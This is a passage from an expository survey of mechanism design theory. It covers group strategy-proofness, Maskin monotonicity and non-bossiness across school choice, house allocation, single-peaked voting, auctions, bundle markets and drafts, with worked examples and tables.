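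The conditions are sufficient for the weak form of group strategy-proofness but not necessary. The mechanism in which agent 1 does favours satisfies the weak form, but it is not respectful, because she can change the others' objects by reordering the two objects she ranks below her own.

Raghavan's later paper, *Influence in Private-Goods Allocation* (2018), looks for other conditions by examining who can influence whom. It reinterprets bossiness as an agent's ability to change another's welfare while her own stays the same. Under mild restrictions, a strategy-proof rule is weakly group strategy-proof if influence is acyclic and also either positive or preserving. Acyclicity and preservation limit who may have influence, while positivity concerns its effects. For example, under deferred acceptance, if a student's ranking undergoes a monotonic transformation and she keeps her school, anyone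 whose school changes is better off. In Takamiya's mechanism for four agents, influence is cyclic because each pair determines what the other pair gets. Raghavan finds that a more general form of student-proposing deferred acceptance, which matches doctors to hospitals, is acyclic, positive and preserving.

*Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies*, which has almost the same title as the paper by Barberà and colleagues, also starts from a new interpretation of bossiness. Its conditions neither imply theirs nor follow from them, but they cover all the rules in the earlier paper, as well as a family of generalised priority rules that the earlier conditions do not cover.

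### How far a student's influence reaches

In the example, student 3 affects students at other schools, but Duque-Rosas and colleagues prove that under deferred acceptance a student cannot change who else attends her own school while remaining there. They call this property *local non-bossiness*. Similarly, a student who remains unassigned cannot change who else is unassigned.

By the earlier lifting argument, the proof only needs to consider a monotonic transformation. The old allocation is then still stable, and the new one is the stable allocation students like best. If the school has an empty seat, Roth's 1986 theorem completes the proof, because it shows that such a school has the same students in every stable allocation.

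The harder case is when the school is full. The students who gain from the change take each other's places in cycles. Since the old allocation was the best stable one for students, each such cycle must give somebody a legitimate complaint under the old report. The proof rearranges the exchanges into a cycle that no student at a school whose intake changes could complain about. Only the student who changed her report could complain about it, so her school's intake must be the same as before.

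A strategy-proof mechanism with this property is also safe, even in the strong sense, against coalitions of students who would attend the same school under honest reports. Students 1 and 3 can manipulate deferred acceptance together because they are at different schools. Duque-Rosas and colleagues conclude that deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism that no group of schoolmates can manipulate. Unlike the full properties, the local ones are not equivalent, because a mechanism can be safe against groups of schoolmates and still let one student change who her schoolmates are.

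This matters when students also care about other people. Suppose each student cares first about her school and then about who else attends it. Her only additional reason to lie would be to change her schoolmates while keeping the same school, which local non-bossiness makes impossible. Deferred acceptance therefore remains the only stable and strategy-proof mechanism. If even one student also cares about who goes to the other schools, there may be no such mechanism. In the example, student 3 would lie on her own if she wanted student 1 to be happy and was otherwise indifferent.

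### Would the indifferent member take part?

The weak form is enough if people collude only when they gain from it. Tierney argues that the realistic threat is collusion in which both members of a pair gain, because they only have to coordinate and need no side payments that could incriminate them. Parents in Boston coordinated openly under the old school assignment system. But Tierney also cites experiments in which most people show some concern for others. This evidence seems to support the strong form, since people who care about others may help them without gaining, as long as they lose nothing themselves.

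Side payments also weaken the case for the weak form. In the earlier Vickrey auction, the winner saves 2 when the second bidder lowers her bid, and if he gives her half of this, she strictly gains too. Families could make similar payments in school choice. The strong form rules out deals in which the helper loses nothing and would accept any payment, however small, but it does not rule out larger bribes for accepting a worse assignment.

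However, a helper can be sure a favour won't hurt her only if she knows that she will get the same object either way. Student 3 gives up her chance of getting *a* when she reports *c* as her favourite. If student 2 had ranked *a*, *c*, *b*, student 3 would have got *a* by reporting honestly and lost it by lying. A student who is unsure of the others' rankings therefore has a reason not to help. The mechanism where agent 1 does favours also fails the strong form, but agent 1 runs no risk by helping, because she gets her first choice whatever the others report.

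It is also not clear that a designer should prevent every favour. Student 3's lie leads to an efficient allocation, hurts nobody, and sets aside only her own priority at a. In their 2017 survey, Barberà and colleagues make a similar point about voting, where some joint misreports make the outcome more efficient. A designer could instead let students waive such priorities openly, as Onur Kesten proposed in 2010.

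### Coalitions that are unsure of the others

Both forms ask whether a coalition can gain at a given profile, as if its members knew everyone's rankings. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021), in *Robust group strategy-proofness*, show that uncertainty can create opportunities for collusion as well as remove them. In one example, Ann, Beth and Carol own a, b and c and use top trading cycles. Ann ranks c, b, a, and Beth ranks c, a, b. They know that Carol likes her own object least, but think she is equally likely to want a or b most. If everyone is honest, Carol swaps with the owner of the object she wants, and the other woman keeps her own. If Ann and Beth each value their first choice at 10, their second at 6 and their third at 1, each expects 5.5 from honest reports. If each instead ranks the other's object first, they swap and get 6 for certain.

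Top trading cycles satisfies the strong form. Whatever Carol's ranking, this lie leaves either Ann or Beth worse off than if both had been honest. They agree to it beforehand because neither knows which of them will be worse off.

Another example does not depend on how much agents value the objects. There are two objects, a and b, and agents may also go without one. Agent 1 has the highest priority for both objects. Agent 2 comes next for a, followed by agent 3, and the order of these two is reversed for b. Agent 2 ranks b first and a second, while agent 3 ranks a first and b second. Agent 1 takes her favourite, which could be either object.

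| Agent 1 takes | Honest: agent 2 | Honest: agent 3 | Joint lie: agent 2 | Joint lie: agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | nothing | b | b | nothing |
| b | a | nothing | nothing | a |

Agents 2 and 3 lie jointly by each accepting only their first choice. If agent 1 is equally likely to take either object, agents 2 and 3 each have a 50% chance of getting their second choice when they report truthfully and a 50% chance of getting their first choice when they lie. Both therefore gain from the lie, however they value the objects. The outcomes are the same under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Since these priorities contain none of Ergin's cycles, both mechanisms satisfy the strong form of group strategy-proofness here.

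*Robust group strategy-proofness* requires that no coalition can justify a joint lie, whatever its members believe. To justify one, each member must expect a strict gain under some belief about the others. She must also believe that her partners have preferences under which they would agree to the lie, based on beliefs that meet the same conditions, and so on without end. Members may hold different beliefs, and none needs to know what the others believe.

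Requiring every member to gain can make an agreement unravel. Suppose two people choose between a small, a medium and a large public project, and the rule picks the smaller of the two sizes they request. They consider both requesting the large one. Someone who wants the small project would never agree. Someone who wants the medium one and prefers large to small gains only if her partner wants the small one, but such a partner would not agree. Someone who wants the large project gains only if her partner wants a smaller one, and no such partner would agree, so no agreement is possible.

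Kivinen and Tumennasan find that the robust condition is stricter than the weak form. With one seat per school, it requires every school to give its top two priorities to the same two students, in either order, and to rank everyone else identically. Deferred acceptance is robust exactly when the priorities meet this requirement or its counterpart for schools with more seats. For top trading cycles, the requirement is necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample has three students and three schools, one of which has two seats.

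The robust condition thus ranks the two mechanisms in the opposite order from the strong form, which top trading cycles always satisfies and deferred acceptance often does not. The robust condition does not imply non-bossiness either. With two agents and three objects, a rule could give agent 1 her favourite object and agent 2 the object that agent 1 ranks second. This rule is bossy, but it is robust because agent 1 can never gain from joining a coalition.

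## Indifference, restricted preferences and bundles

The equivalence between Maskin monotonicity and group strategy-proofness holds when agents are never indifferent between two objects, may have any ranking, and care only about their own assignment. Practical problems often break one of these assumptions. A student may not mind which of two similar rooms she gets, residents choosing a site for a bus stop mostly want it near home, and people who share season tickets each receive several. The two directions of the equivalence depend on different assumptions, so one can hold when the other fails.

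### Takamiya's Conditions A and B

Takamiya's two domain conditions, described earlier with the proof, each support one half of the theorem. They apply to any kind of outcome, including a list of payments.

Every group strategy-proof mechanism is Maskin monotonic under *Condition A*, which fixes in advance the outcomes between which each agent is indifferent and requires that, for any two different outcomes, at least one agent is not indifferent between them.

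*Condition B*, under which every Maskin monotonic mechanism is group strategy-proof, guarantees a mixture of true and false preferences. Take any true preferences $R_S$ and false preferences $R'_S$ of a coalition $S$. If every member truly finds $y$ at least as good as $x$, and some member strictly prefers it, the domain must contain preferences $R^*_S$ with

$$L(x, R_i) \subseteq L(x, R^*_i) \quad \text{and} \quad L(y, R'_i) \subseteq L(y, R^*_i) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

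Condition A continues to hold when preferences are removed from a domain, but Condition B may not. Suppose agent 1 has only two possible rankings of four objects and agent 2 always receives c.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 1 receives |
|---|---|
| d, a, b, c | b |
| a, c, d, b | a |

If her true ranking is d, a, b, c, she gains by reporting the other one, because she then receives a, which she prefers to b. The mechanism is still Maskin monotonic, because neither ranking is a monotonic transformation of the other at the object she receives. Changing from the true ranking to the other moves c above b, and changing back moves d above a. Maskin monotonicity would rule out the mechanism only if agent 1 could also have a ranking with a at the top and b above c, which she cannot.

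Takamiya's essentially strict domains, in which each agent may rank fixed classes of outcomes in any strict order, satisfy both conditions. These domains allow some kinds of indifference. Suppose a college has several identical rooms of each type and everyone cares only about the type. If we treat allocations that differ only in which room of a given type each person gets as the same outcome, the domain is essentially strict and the theorem applies.

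### When agents may be indifferent between objects

Indifference is harder to handle when it varies across agents and the organiser learns about it only from their reports. Condition A then fails, because an agent may be indifferent between b and c under one preference and prefer b under another.

Condition B still holds if agents may have any ranking, including those with ties. A coalition member who truly prefers $y_i$ to $x_i$ can rank $y_i$ first and $x_i$ second, as before. A member who is indifferent between them can tie them at the top. Takamiya therefore notes that Maskin monotonicity still implies group strategy-proofness, with essentially the same proof.

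This implication is nearly trivial, however, because a Maskin monotonic mechanism must be constant if agents can be indifferent between all the objects. Suppose that such a mechanism chooses $x$ at some profile. If every agent then becomes indifferent between all the objects, no one prefers another object to their assigned one, so the mechanism must still choose $x$. The same argument applies to the allocation it chooses at any other profile. Since the mechanism can return only one allocation when everyone is totally indifferent, it must return that allocation at every profile. Berga and Moreno (2008), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, credit a general theorem of this kind to Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who published it in 1987.

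When all ties are possible, any mechanism that is not constant violates Maskin monotonicity, including many that people would want to use. Some of these are still group strategy-proof, while others lose that property. Top trading cycles is group strategy-proof with strict preferences, but not if the organiser breaks ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, under which an agent who is indifferent between b and c points to the owner of b.

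| Agent | Owns | True preferences | Outcome if all are honest | Outcome if agent 1 reports c, b, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b and c tied, then a | b | c |
| 2 | b | a, b, c | a | b |
| 3 | c | a, b, c | c | a |

If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 swap, and agent 3 keeps the object she likes least. If agent 1 claims to prefer c, she swaps with agent 3 instead. She is just as happy as before and agent 3 gets her first choice, so agents 1 and 3 can manipulate the mechanism together.

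The mechanism is still strategy-proof, because it converts an honest agent's report into a strict ranking that agrees with all her true strict preferences. It is also non-bossy. Non-bossiness applies only when an agent's object stays the same, and agent 1's lie changes hers from b to c, even though she is indifferent between the two. Takamiya, who traces the mechanism to Bird, uses it to show that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness no longer imply group strategy-proofness when ties are possible.

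Maskin monotonicity fails for a related reason. Agent 1 gets c when she reports c, b, a. If she then becomes indifferent between b and c, no object has risen above c in her ranking, but the alphabetical rule now gives her b. The outcome under truthful reports in the table is also inefficient, because agents 1 and 3 could exchange b and c, which would help agent 3 without hurting agent 1.

Weak group strategy-proofness still holds. Anyone who is strictly better off under her true preferences is also better off under the strict ranking that the alphabetical rule derives from them. If a misreport made every member of a coalition strictly better off, the coalition could therefore manipulate top trading cycles with strict preferences, which is impossible.

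Takamiya gives a second mechanism, which is group strategy-proof but not Maskin monotonic. Agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b. If both have strict preferences, the mechanism uses top trading cycles. If only one has a strict preference, she gets her favourite and the other agent gets the remaining object. If both are indifferent, each keeps her own. Suppose that agent 1 is indifferent and agent 2 prefers a, so agent 2 gets a. If agent 2 becomes indifferent too, a has not fallen in her ranking, so Maskin monotonicity requires that she still get a, but the mechanism gives her b. The theorem's proof relies on some agent minding any change in the allocation and being able to exploit it, but here both agents are indifferent once agent 2's preferences change.

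In his third mechanism, agent 3 always keeps her own object c, and her report decides whether agents 1 and 2 swap a and b when both are indifferent between the two objects. Otherwise agents 1 and 2 trade as they would by themselves. Agent 3 can therefore change what the others receive without changing her own object, which makes the mechanism bossy. But she can do so only when both of them are indifferent, so the mechanism is group strategy-proof. With strict preferences, no group strategy-proof mechanism is bossy.

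Takamiya finds that when all ties are possible, only one of the equivalences for strict preferences still holds, the one between Maskin monotonicity and the combination of individual monotonicity and non-bossiness. Individual monotonicity still implies strategy-proofness, but the converse fails. The two-agent mechanism is strategy-proof but not individually monotonic, because agent 2's own object changes.

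### Conditions on one agent's preferences

Klaus and Bochet study the link between monotonicity and individual strategy-proofness, so their two conditions concern one agent at a time.

- *Condition R1.* Whenever an agent prefers $y$ to $x$ under a possible preference $R_i$, she has another possible preference $R'_i$ that ranks $y$ among the best outcomes and satisfies $L(x, R_i) \subseteq L(x, R'_i)$.
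- *Condition R2.* Suppose that $R'_i$ differs from $R_i$ and is a monotonic transformation of it at $x$. Then any outcome that gives her something other than $x_i$, and that she found no better than $x$ under $R_i$, is strictly worse than $x$ under $R'_i$.

Under R1, individual monotonicity implies strategy-proofness, because $R'_i$ serves as the third ranking in the usual proof. Under R2, strategy-proofness implies individual monotonicity. Suppose that a monotonic transformation of agent $i$'s preference at $x$ changes the outcome from $x$ to $y$, and that her own assignment changes. By strategy-proofness, she finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ under the old preference and $y$ at least as good as $x$ under the new one, which R2 rules out. Strict preferences satisfy R2.

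On a domain that satisfies both conditions, an allocation mechanism is Maskin monotonic exactly when it is strategy-proof and non-bossy. In an election, individual monotonicity and Maskin monotonicity are the same property, so a voting rule on such a domain is Maskin monotonic exactly when it is strategy-proof.

Klaus and Bochet apply their conditions mainly to problems such as placing a public facility on a street. An agent's preferences are *single-peaked* if she has a best point, her peak, and likes points less as they get further from it in either direction. She may rank points on opposite sides of the peak in any way, including as equally good. The table lists the domains Klaus and Bochet check.

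| Domain | Possible preferences | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strict rankings | any order without ties | yes | yes |
| Strict single-peaked | single-peaked without ties | yes | yes |
| Left-right single-peaked, or its mirror image | single-peaked, and every point on one given side of the peak beats every point on the other | yes | yes |
| Symmetric single-peaked | only the distance from the peak matters | no | yes |
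| Separable quadratic | squared distance from the peak, with a weight for each dimension | no | yes |
| Strictly convex norm | distance from the peak, by a measure whose spheres have no straight edges | no | yes |
| Single-peaked | ties across the peak are possible | yes | no |
| Single-peaked with an outside option | all points outside some interval are equally bad | yes | no |
| Single-plateaued | a whole interval of points may be equally best | yes | no |
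| Dasgupta–Hammond–Maskin | flat stretches are also possible below the top | yes | no |
| Convex star-shaped | single-peaked along every line through the peak, with no dents in the sets of better points | yes | no |
| Star-shaped | the same, but dents are possible | no | no |

The left-right domain fits a street that is safe at one end and grows more dangerous towards the other. Each resident would most like a phone booth outside her own house, but prefers any spot on the safer side of her house to any spot on the more dangerous side.

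When voters may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity are equivalent, and only dictatorships satisfy them if three or more outcomes are attainable. Other rules can satisfy both when preferences are restricted. Berga and Moreno note that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, choosing the median of their peaks is both strategy-proof and Maskin monotonic.

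### A strategy-proof rule that is not monotonic

R2 fails if single-peaked preferences may include ties. Suppose voter 1 alone chooses between the points 0.2 and 0.8 on a street from 0 to 1. She gets the point she prefers. If she is indifferent, the rule picks 0.2 if her peak is at 0.5 or below, and 0.8 otherwise. Klaus and Bochet's version of this example breaks ties by whether the peak is a rational number.

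The rule is strategy-proof, since an honest report always gets her a point she likes at least as much as the other. Suppose her peak moves from 0.4 to 0.6 while she remains indifferent between the two points. Under both preferences, the points she finds no better than 0.2 are those from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1. The change is therefore a monotonic transformation at 0.2, but the outcome moves to 0.8.

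Ordinary non-bossiness does not exclude this rule, because every voting rule satisfies it. Berga and Moreno use a version for elections, which Ritz introduced as noncorruptibility. It requires that a voter who changes her preferences cannot change the outcome if she is indifferent between the old and new outcomes under both her old and new preferences. They prove that on the single-peaked domain, a rule is Maskin monotonic exactly when it is strategy-proof and satisfies this condition.

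Even so, Maskin monotonicity does not imply the strong form of group strategy-proofness on this domain. Suppose three voters choose between 0.2 and 0.8 by majority, where indifferent voters abstain and ties go to 0.2. Berga and Moreno show that this type of rule is Maskin monotonic and strategy-proof. Now suppose voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 prefers 0.2 and voter 3 prefers 0.8. If all three report truthfully, the vote is tied and the outcome is 0.2. If voter 1 instead claims to prefer 0.8, then 0.8 wins, which leaves her no worse off and makes voter 3 better off.

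Condition B fails here because the mixed preference it requires does not exist. If voter 1's false preference peaks at 0.8, her mixed preference must rank 0.8 at the top but not above 0.2. The two points would have to tie for best, but a single-peaked preference has only one best point.

A single-plateaued preference can have a plateau from 0.2 to 0.8, so the single-plateaued domain satisfies Condition B. But such wide plateaus make Maskin monotonicity too strong, just as indifference between objects does. Suppose a rule chooses $x$ at one profile and $y$ at another. A third profile in which everyone's plateau stretches from $x$ to $y$ is a monotonic transformation of both, so a Maskin monotonic rule would have to choose both points there. Berga and Moreno conclude that only constant rules are Maskin monotonic on this domain.

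They therefore propose a weaker condition. It requires the outcome to stay the same only if, for every agent, all alternatives that were strictly worse than the outcome remain strictly worse and no alternative that was tied with it becomes strictly better. On the single-plateaued domain, a rule satisfies this *weak Maskin monotonicity* exactly when it is strategy-proof and satisfies Ritz's condition. The condition also suits allocation problems with ties. Top trading cycles with alphabetical tie-breaking satisfies it, because such preference changes never move another object above the assigned one in the strict ranking that the tie-breaking produces.

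### A monotonic rule that is not strategy-proof

Symmetric single-peaked preferences satisfy R2 but not R1, so a rule can be Maskin monotonic and still not be strategy-proof. Suppose a rule considers only voter 1's reported peak, choosing that peak if it is at most 0.5 and choosing 0.8 otherwise. If her true peak is 0.6, reporting it gives her 0.8, which is 0.2 away. Reporting 0.5 gives her 0.5, which is only 0.1 away.

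The rule is still Maskin monotonic. If the outcome is her peak, no other symmetric preference has that peak, so there is no monotonic transformation to consider. If the outcome is 0.8, every monotonic transformation leaves her peak above 0.5, so the outcome remains 0.8.

The usual proof of strategy-proofness needs a preference that has 0.5 at the top and ranks nothing above 0.8 that the voter originally ranked below it. The voter with her peak at 0.6 ranks 0.3 below 0.8, but the only symmetric preference with 0.5 at the top ranks 0.3 above 0.8, so no symmetric preference meets this requirement.

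Klaus and Bochet state this example for any two points, but on a street from 0 to 1 it works only if the lower point is at least half the higher one. Suppose the points are 0.1 and 0.9. A voter whose peak is at 0.3 gets 0.9. If her peak moves to 0.05, the points she likes no better than 0.9 are still those from 0.9 to 1, so Maskin monotonicity requires the outcome to stay at 0.9, but it moves to 0.05.

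### Richness

Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin gave an earlier condition in 1979. They call a domain *rich* if, whenever $x$ does not fall relative to $y$ as an agent's preference changes from $R_i$ to $R'_i$, the domain contains a preference that is a monotonic transformation of $R_i$ at $x$ and of $R'_i$ at $y$. They proved that every Maskin monotonic rule on a rich domain is strategy-proof.

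For an agent who prefers $y$ to $x$ under $R_i$, richness requires the same mixture as Condition B, because its supposition always holds when $x$ is below $y$. The two conditions differ for an agent who is indifferent between $x$ and $y$. Condition B requires a mixture whatever she falsely reports, while richness requires one only if the false preference does not rank $y$ above $x$. In the majority example, voter 1 is indifferent and falsely ranks 0.8 above 0.2, so richness requires nothing. This is why the single-peaked domain can be rich without satisfying Condition B, and why richness is enough for individual strategy-proofness but not for the strong group form.

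Klaus and Bochet show that neither richness nor R1 implies the other. When agents always want more of every good, as in many models of trade, the domain can be rich but does not satisfy R1, because no agent has a preference that ranks a modest amount as best.

A domain with four outcomes and six preferences shows that R1 does not imply richness. One preference ranks a first, then x and y tied, then b. Another ranks b first, then x and y tied, then a. Richness would require a preference under which x has not fallen relative to b, y has not fallen relative to a, and x and y are still tied. Both would then have to be tied at the top, which is not true of any of the six preferences. R1 requires nothing in this case because it applies only when an agent strictly prefers one of the two outcomes to the other.

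These conditions all start from Maskin monotonicity or something close to it. *Two necessary conditions for strategy-proofness* instead starts from two weaker properties that every strategy-proof rule has, a form of monotonicity and an invariance to reshuffling, and identifies "intertwined" domains on which they are also sufficient. These include the domains of single-peaked preferences, for both public and private goods, and the domains in simple house allocation models.

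### The second-price auction

The theorem also does not apply to problems with payments. In a Vickrey (second-price) auction, a bidder's outcome specifies whether she gets the object and what she pays. If bidder 1 values the object at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6, bidder 1 wins and pays 6.

Suppose bidder 2's value falls to 5. She still gets nothing and pays nothing. She used to find this at least as good as buying the object at any price of 6 or more, and the same is now true of any price of 5 or more. Her lower contour set has grown, so the change is a monotonic transformation. Maskin monotonicity would require the outcome, including bidder 1's payment, to stay the same, but bidder 1 now pays 5.

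The auction is also bossy, so it is not group strategy-proof in the strong form either. If bidder 2's true value is 6 and she bids 5, she is no worse off and bidder 1 pays 1 less.

Auctions satisfy neither of Takamiya's conditions. Condition A fails because a bidder's indifferences depend on her value. A bidder who values the object at 6 is indifferent between getting nothing and buying it for 6, but a bidder who values it at 5 is not.

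Condition B fails too, and without it a Maskin monotonic sale may not even be strategy-proof. Suppose a seller gives the object to a buyer who reports a value of at least 7 and charges her 5. A monotonic transformation can only lower the value of a buyer who gets nothing, or raise the value of one who gets the object, so the outcome never changes. But a buyer whose true value is 6 gains 1 by claiming a value of 7. No mixed preference exists in this case, because its value would have to be at most 6, so that getting nothing has not become worse, and at least 7, so that buying for 5 has not become worse.

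### Bundles

When each agent receives several objects, the theorem still holds if her preferences can be any strict ranking of bundles, because each bundle can then be treated as a single object. Takamiya's general version of the theorem covers this case.

But the assumption is demanding. Three objects form eight bundles, counting the empty one, and an agent could rank these bundles in 40,320 ways. Ten objects form 1,024 bundles. Mechanisms for bundles therefore often restrict preferences, and each restriction removes rankings that the proof may need.

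*Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* (Feng 2025) studies agents who each own one object of every type, such as a house and a car, and must end up with one of each. Preferences are *separable* if an agent ranks the objects of each type and is always better off when one component of her bundle improves and the others stay the same. For agents with separable preferences, running top trading cycles separately for each type is strategy-proof and non-bossy, but Feng gives an example in which two agents jointly manipulate it.

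Agent 1 owns house H1 and car C1, and agent 2 owns H2 and C2. Both prefer H2 to H1 and C1 to C2, but agent 1 cares more about the house and agent 2 about the car.

| Agent | Owns | True ranking of bundles | Outcome if both are honest | Outcome of the joint lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 C1 | H2 C1, H2 C2, H1 C1, H1 C2 | H1 C1 | H2 C2 |
| 2 | H2 C2 | H2 C1, H1 C1, H2 C2, H1 C2 | H2 C2 | H1 C1 |

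If both report truthfully, nobody trades, because agent 2 wants to keep her house and agent 1 wants to keep her car. If agent 1 pretends to prefer C2 and agent 2 pretends to prefer H1, they swap both objects. Each then gets her second-choice bundle instead of her third, so the mechanism violates even the weak form of group strategy-proofness.

It is nevertheless Maskin monotonic. The separable preferences here are strict, and with strict preferences strategy-proofness and non-bossiness imply Maskin monotonicity, however few rankings are possible. The converse argument breaks down because agent 1's mixed ranking would have to put H2 C2 first while keeping H1 C1 above H1 C2. No separable ranking can do this, because if H2 C2 is her favourite bundle, she must prefer C2 to C1 and therefore H1 C2 to H1 C1.

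With separable preferences, group strategy-proofness therefore still implies Maskin monotonicity, but the converse no longer holds. Feng points out that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together don't imply group strategy-proofness either.

Restricting agents to trading their whole endowments restores group strategy-proofness. Top trading cycles then works as if each endowment were one object. In the example, the two agents would swap everything without having to lie. However, the restriction prevents some useful trades. If each agent wanted the other's car but preferred to keep her own house, and cared more about the house than the car, the type-by-type mechanism would let them swap cars, but under whole-endowment trading they would not trade at all.

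Preferences are *lexicographic* if an agent ranks the types by importance and compares two bundles by the most important type in which they differ. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets* (2016) proposes a version of top trading cycles for such agents. In each round, each agent seeks an object of the most important type they have not yet received, so one agent can trade a house for a car. The mechanism is non-bossy, and it is group strategy-proof as long as agents cannot lie about which types matter most to them. In the example above, the mechanism makes the full swap when both agents report honestly, because this is the only efficient allocation that leaves neither worse off than at the start.

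The equivalence theorem still fails when each agent's order of importance is fixed. The rankings in the table are already lexicographic, with houses first for agent 1 and cars first for agent 2, and neither agent changes this order when she lies. The type-by-type mechanism is therefore Maskin monotonic but manipulable on this smaller domain too. For lexicographic preferences, group strategy-proofness does not follow from Maskin monotonicity and must be proved separately.

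### Monotonicity object by object

In many practical procedures, people rank only single objects, even though they receive several. In a draft, for example, they take turns to pick in a fixed order. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026), in *Who Picks First?*, define a form of Maskin monotonicity for this setting. The allocation must stay the same if, for every agent $i$ and every object $y$ that she receives, no object that ranked below $y$ has risen above it:

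$$\{\, z : y \mathrel{R_i} z \,\} \subseteq \{\, z : y \mathrel{R'_i} z \,\} \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } x_i.$$

If each agent receives one object, this condition is ordinary Maskin monotonicity. If agents receive bundles, it is weaker, because it applies only when an agent also continues to rank the objects within her own bundle in the same order. Ordinary Maskin monotonicity over bundles does not require this.

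The difference appears in a draft of three objects in which agent 1 picks first and last and agent 2 picks second. Agent 2 prefers a to c and c to b.

| Agent 1's report | First pick | Agent 2's pick | Last pick | Agent 1's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | c | b | a and b |
| b, a, c | b | a | c | b and c |

Agent 1's best pair is a and b under both reports, so no other pair ranks above it when she changes her report from a, b, c to b, a, c. Maskin monotonicity over bundles therefore requires that she keep this pair, and the draft violates this requirement. The object-by-object condition imposes no requirement here, because b has moved above a, one of her objects.

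The same two reports also show that object-wise monotonicity does not imply strategy-proofness. If agent 1's true ranking is b, a, c, she gets b and c by reporting it. If she reports a, b, c instead, she takes a, the contested object, first and still gets b at her last turn because agent 2 does not want it, so she ends up with a instead of c. No mixed ranking exists here, because it would have to place b above a, as in her true ranking, and a above b, as in her false report.

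Chernulich and Yenmez divide the condition into two parts. First, how an agent ranks the objects she does not receive relative to each other must not affect the allocation. Second, the allocation must not change when her ranking changes only by moving one of her objects up past objects she does not receive. They prove that strategy-proof and non-bossy rules satisfy both parts, where strategy-proofness means that an agent who reports truthfully always gets a bundle at least as good, object by object, as she would get by lying. The draft shows that the converse is false.

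Object-wise monotonicity does not prevent lying, but it does help identify drafts. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that a rule is a draft with a fixed picking order exactly when it is object-wise monotonic, always hands out every object, and does not depend on the objects' names. For the harder direction, suppose all agents report the same ranking, and note who gets its first object, who gets its second, and so on. Since names do not matter, this sequence of agents is the same for every common ranking.

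Now take any profile, run a draft with that sequence, and list the objects in the order they are picked. If every agent reported this list as her ranking, the rule would give the same allocation as the draft. When each agent switches from this list to her actual ranking, no object overtakes one she received, because she preferred each of her picks to everything picked later. By object-wise monotonicity, the rule's allocation stays the same, so the rule gives the draft's allocation at every profile.

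A draft is strategy-proof when each agent makes all her picks in a row. If someone else picks between an agent's turns, she can gain as agent 1 did, by taking a contested object early and leaving a safe one for later. Chernulich and Yenmez point out that an agent who judges her reports only by their worst or best possible result has no reason to lie in any draft. But they also cite Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon's study of the draft that Harvard Business School used to allocate elective courses, which found that students misreported substantially and that this materially reduced their welfare.

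## Testing pairs instead of coalitions, and the mechanisms that pass

When each agent receives one object and may have any strict ranking of the objects, a designer can test whether a mechanism is group strategy-proof by checking only single agents and pairs. Economists have used this fact to describe every efficient mechanism that no group can manipulate, for several kinds of allocation problem.

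### From coalitions to pairs

A mechanism is *pairwise strategy-proof* if no single agent and no pair can manipulate it in the strong sense. Every group strategy-proof mechanism has this property, and the converse follows from the equivalence theorem. If a monotonic transformation changes the allocation, one agent can manipulate alone or with a single partner who reports truthfully. A pairwise strategy-proof mechanism must therefore be Maskin monotonic, and no coalition of any size can manipulate a Maskin monotonic mechanism. Pápai proved the converse for house allocation in 2000, and Samson Alva extended it to a broad class of preference domains in 2017.

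If a larger coalition can manipulate at one profile, the theorem guarantees that some pair can manipulate, but possibly at a different profile. In Takamiya's mechanism with four agents, each pair's paper trade decides what the other pair receives. Suppose all four honestly prefer to keep their own objects on paper. Agents 1 and 2 can help agent 3 by both pretending to want a swap, so the three of them can manipulate the mechanism. No pair can do so here, because there is no swap if only one of agents 1 and 2 lies, and neither of them gains if both lie without agent 3. At a profile where agent 1 truly wants the swap and agent 2 does not, agent 2 can bring it about by herself, so agents 2 and 3 form a manipulating pair. A designer who tests pairs must therefore test them at every profile.

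The reduction also fails for the weak form of group strategy-proofness, in which every member must strictly gain. Suppose three agents share six objects. Agent 1 always gets a or b, agent 2 gets c or d, and agent 3 gets e or f, according to these rules:

- Agent 2 gets d if agent 1 ranks a above b, and c otherwise.
- Agent 3 gets f if agent 2 ranks c above d, and e otherwise.
- Agent 1 gets b if agent 3 ranks e above f, and a otherwise.

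If agent 1 prefers a to b, agent 2 prefers c to d and agent 3 prefers e to f, truthful reports give each agent the worse of her two objects. If all three lie, each gets the better one. But no two agents can both strictly gain by lying, because in every pair, one agent's object depends only on the report of the agent left out.

### The cost of checking

With ten agents there are 1,023 possible coalitions, but only 55 single agents and pairs. The larger saving comes from the number of reports to compare. In his 2006 paper, Takamiya estimates the work for $n$ agents who each have at most $c$ possible rankings. A direct test of group strategy-proofness goes through $2^n$ coalitions, $c^n$ profiles and up to $c^n$ joint misreports, while a test of Maskin monotonicity goes through $n$ agents, $c^n$ profiles and $c$ new rankings for one agent:

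$$O(2^n c^{2n}) \quad \text{against} \quad O(n\,c^{\,n+1}).$$

With three agents and three objects, there are 3,240 one-agent comparisons and, as counted earlier, 46,440 ordered pairs of profiles. With four agents and four objects, the counts rise to about 30.5 million and about 110 billion.

A computer can easily make 30 million comparisons, but testing pairs instead of coalitions does not make exhaustive testing practical for much larger problems, because the number of profiles grows too quickly. Ten agents who rank ten objects have about $4 \times 10^{65}$ possible profiles. For problems of that size, the reduction to pairs is useful mainly in proofs, where an author can study two agents at a time.

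### What two agents can do

Root and Ahn build their analysis on *marginal mechanisms*. Fixing the reports of all agents except $i$ and $j$ leaves a two-agent mechanism that takes the rankings of $i$ and $j$ and returns their two objects. Any manipulation by one or two agents is a manipulation of some marginal mechanism, so a mechanism is group strategy-proof exactly when all its marginal mechanisms are.

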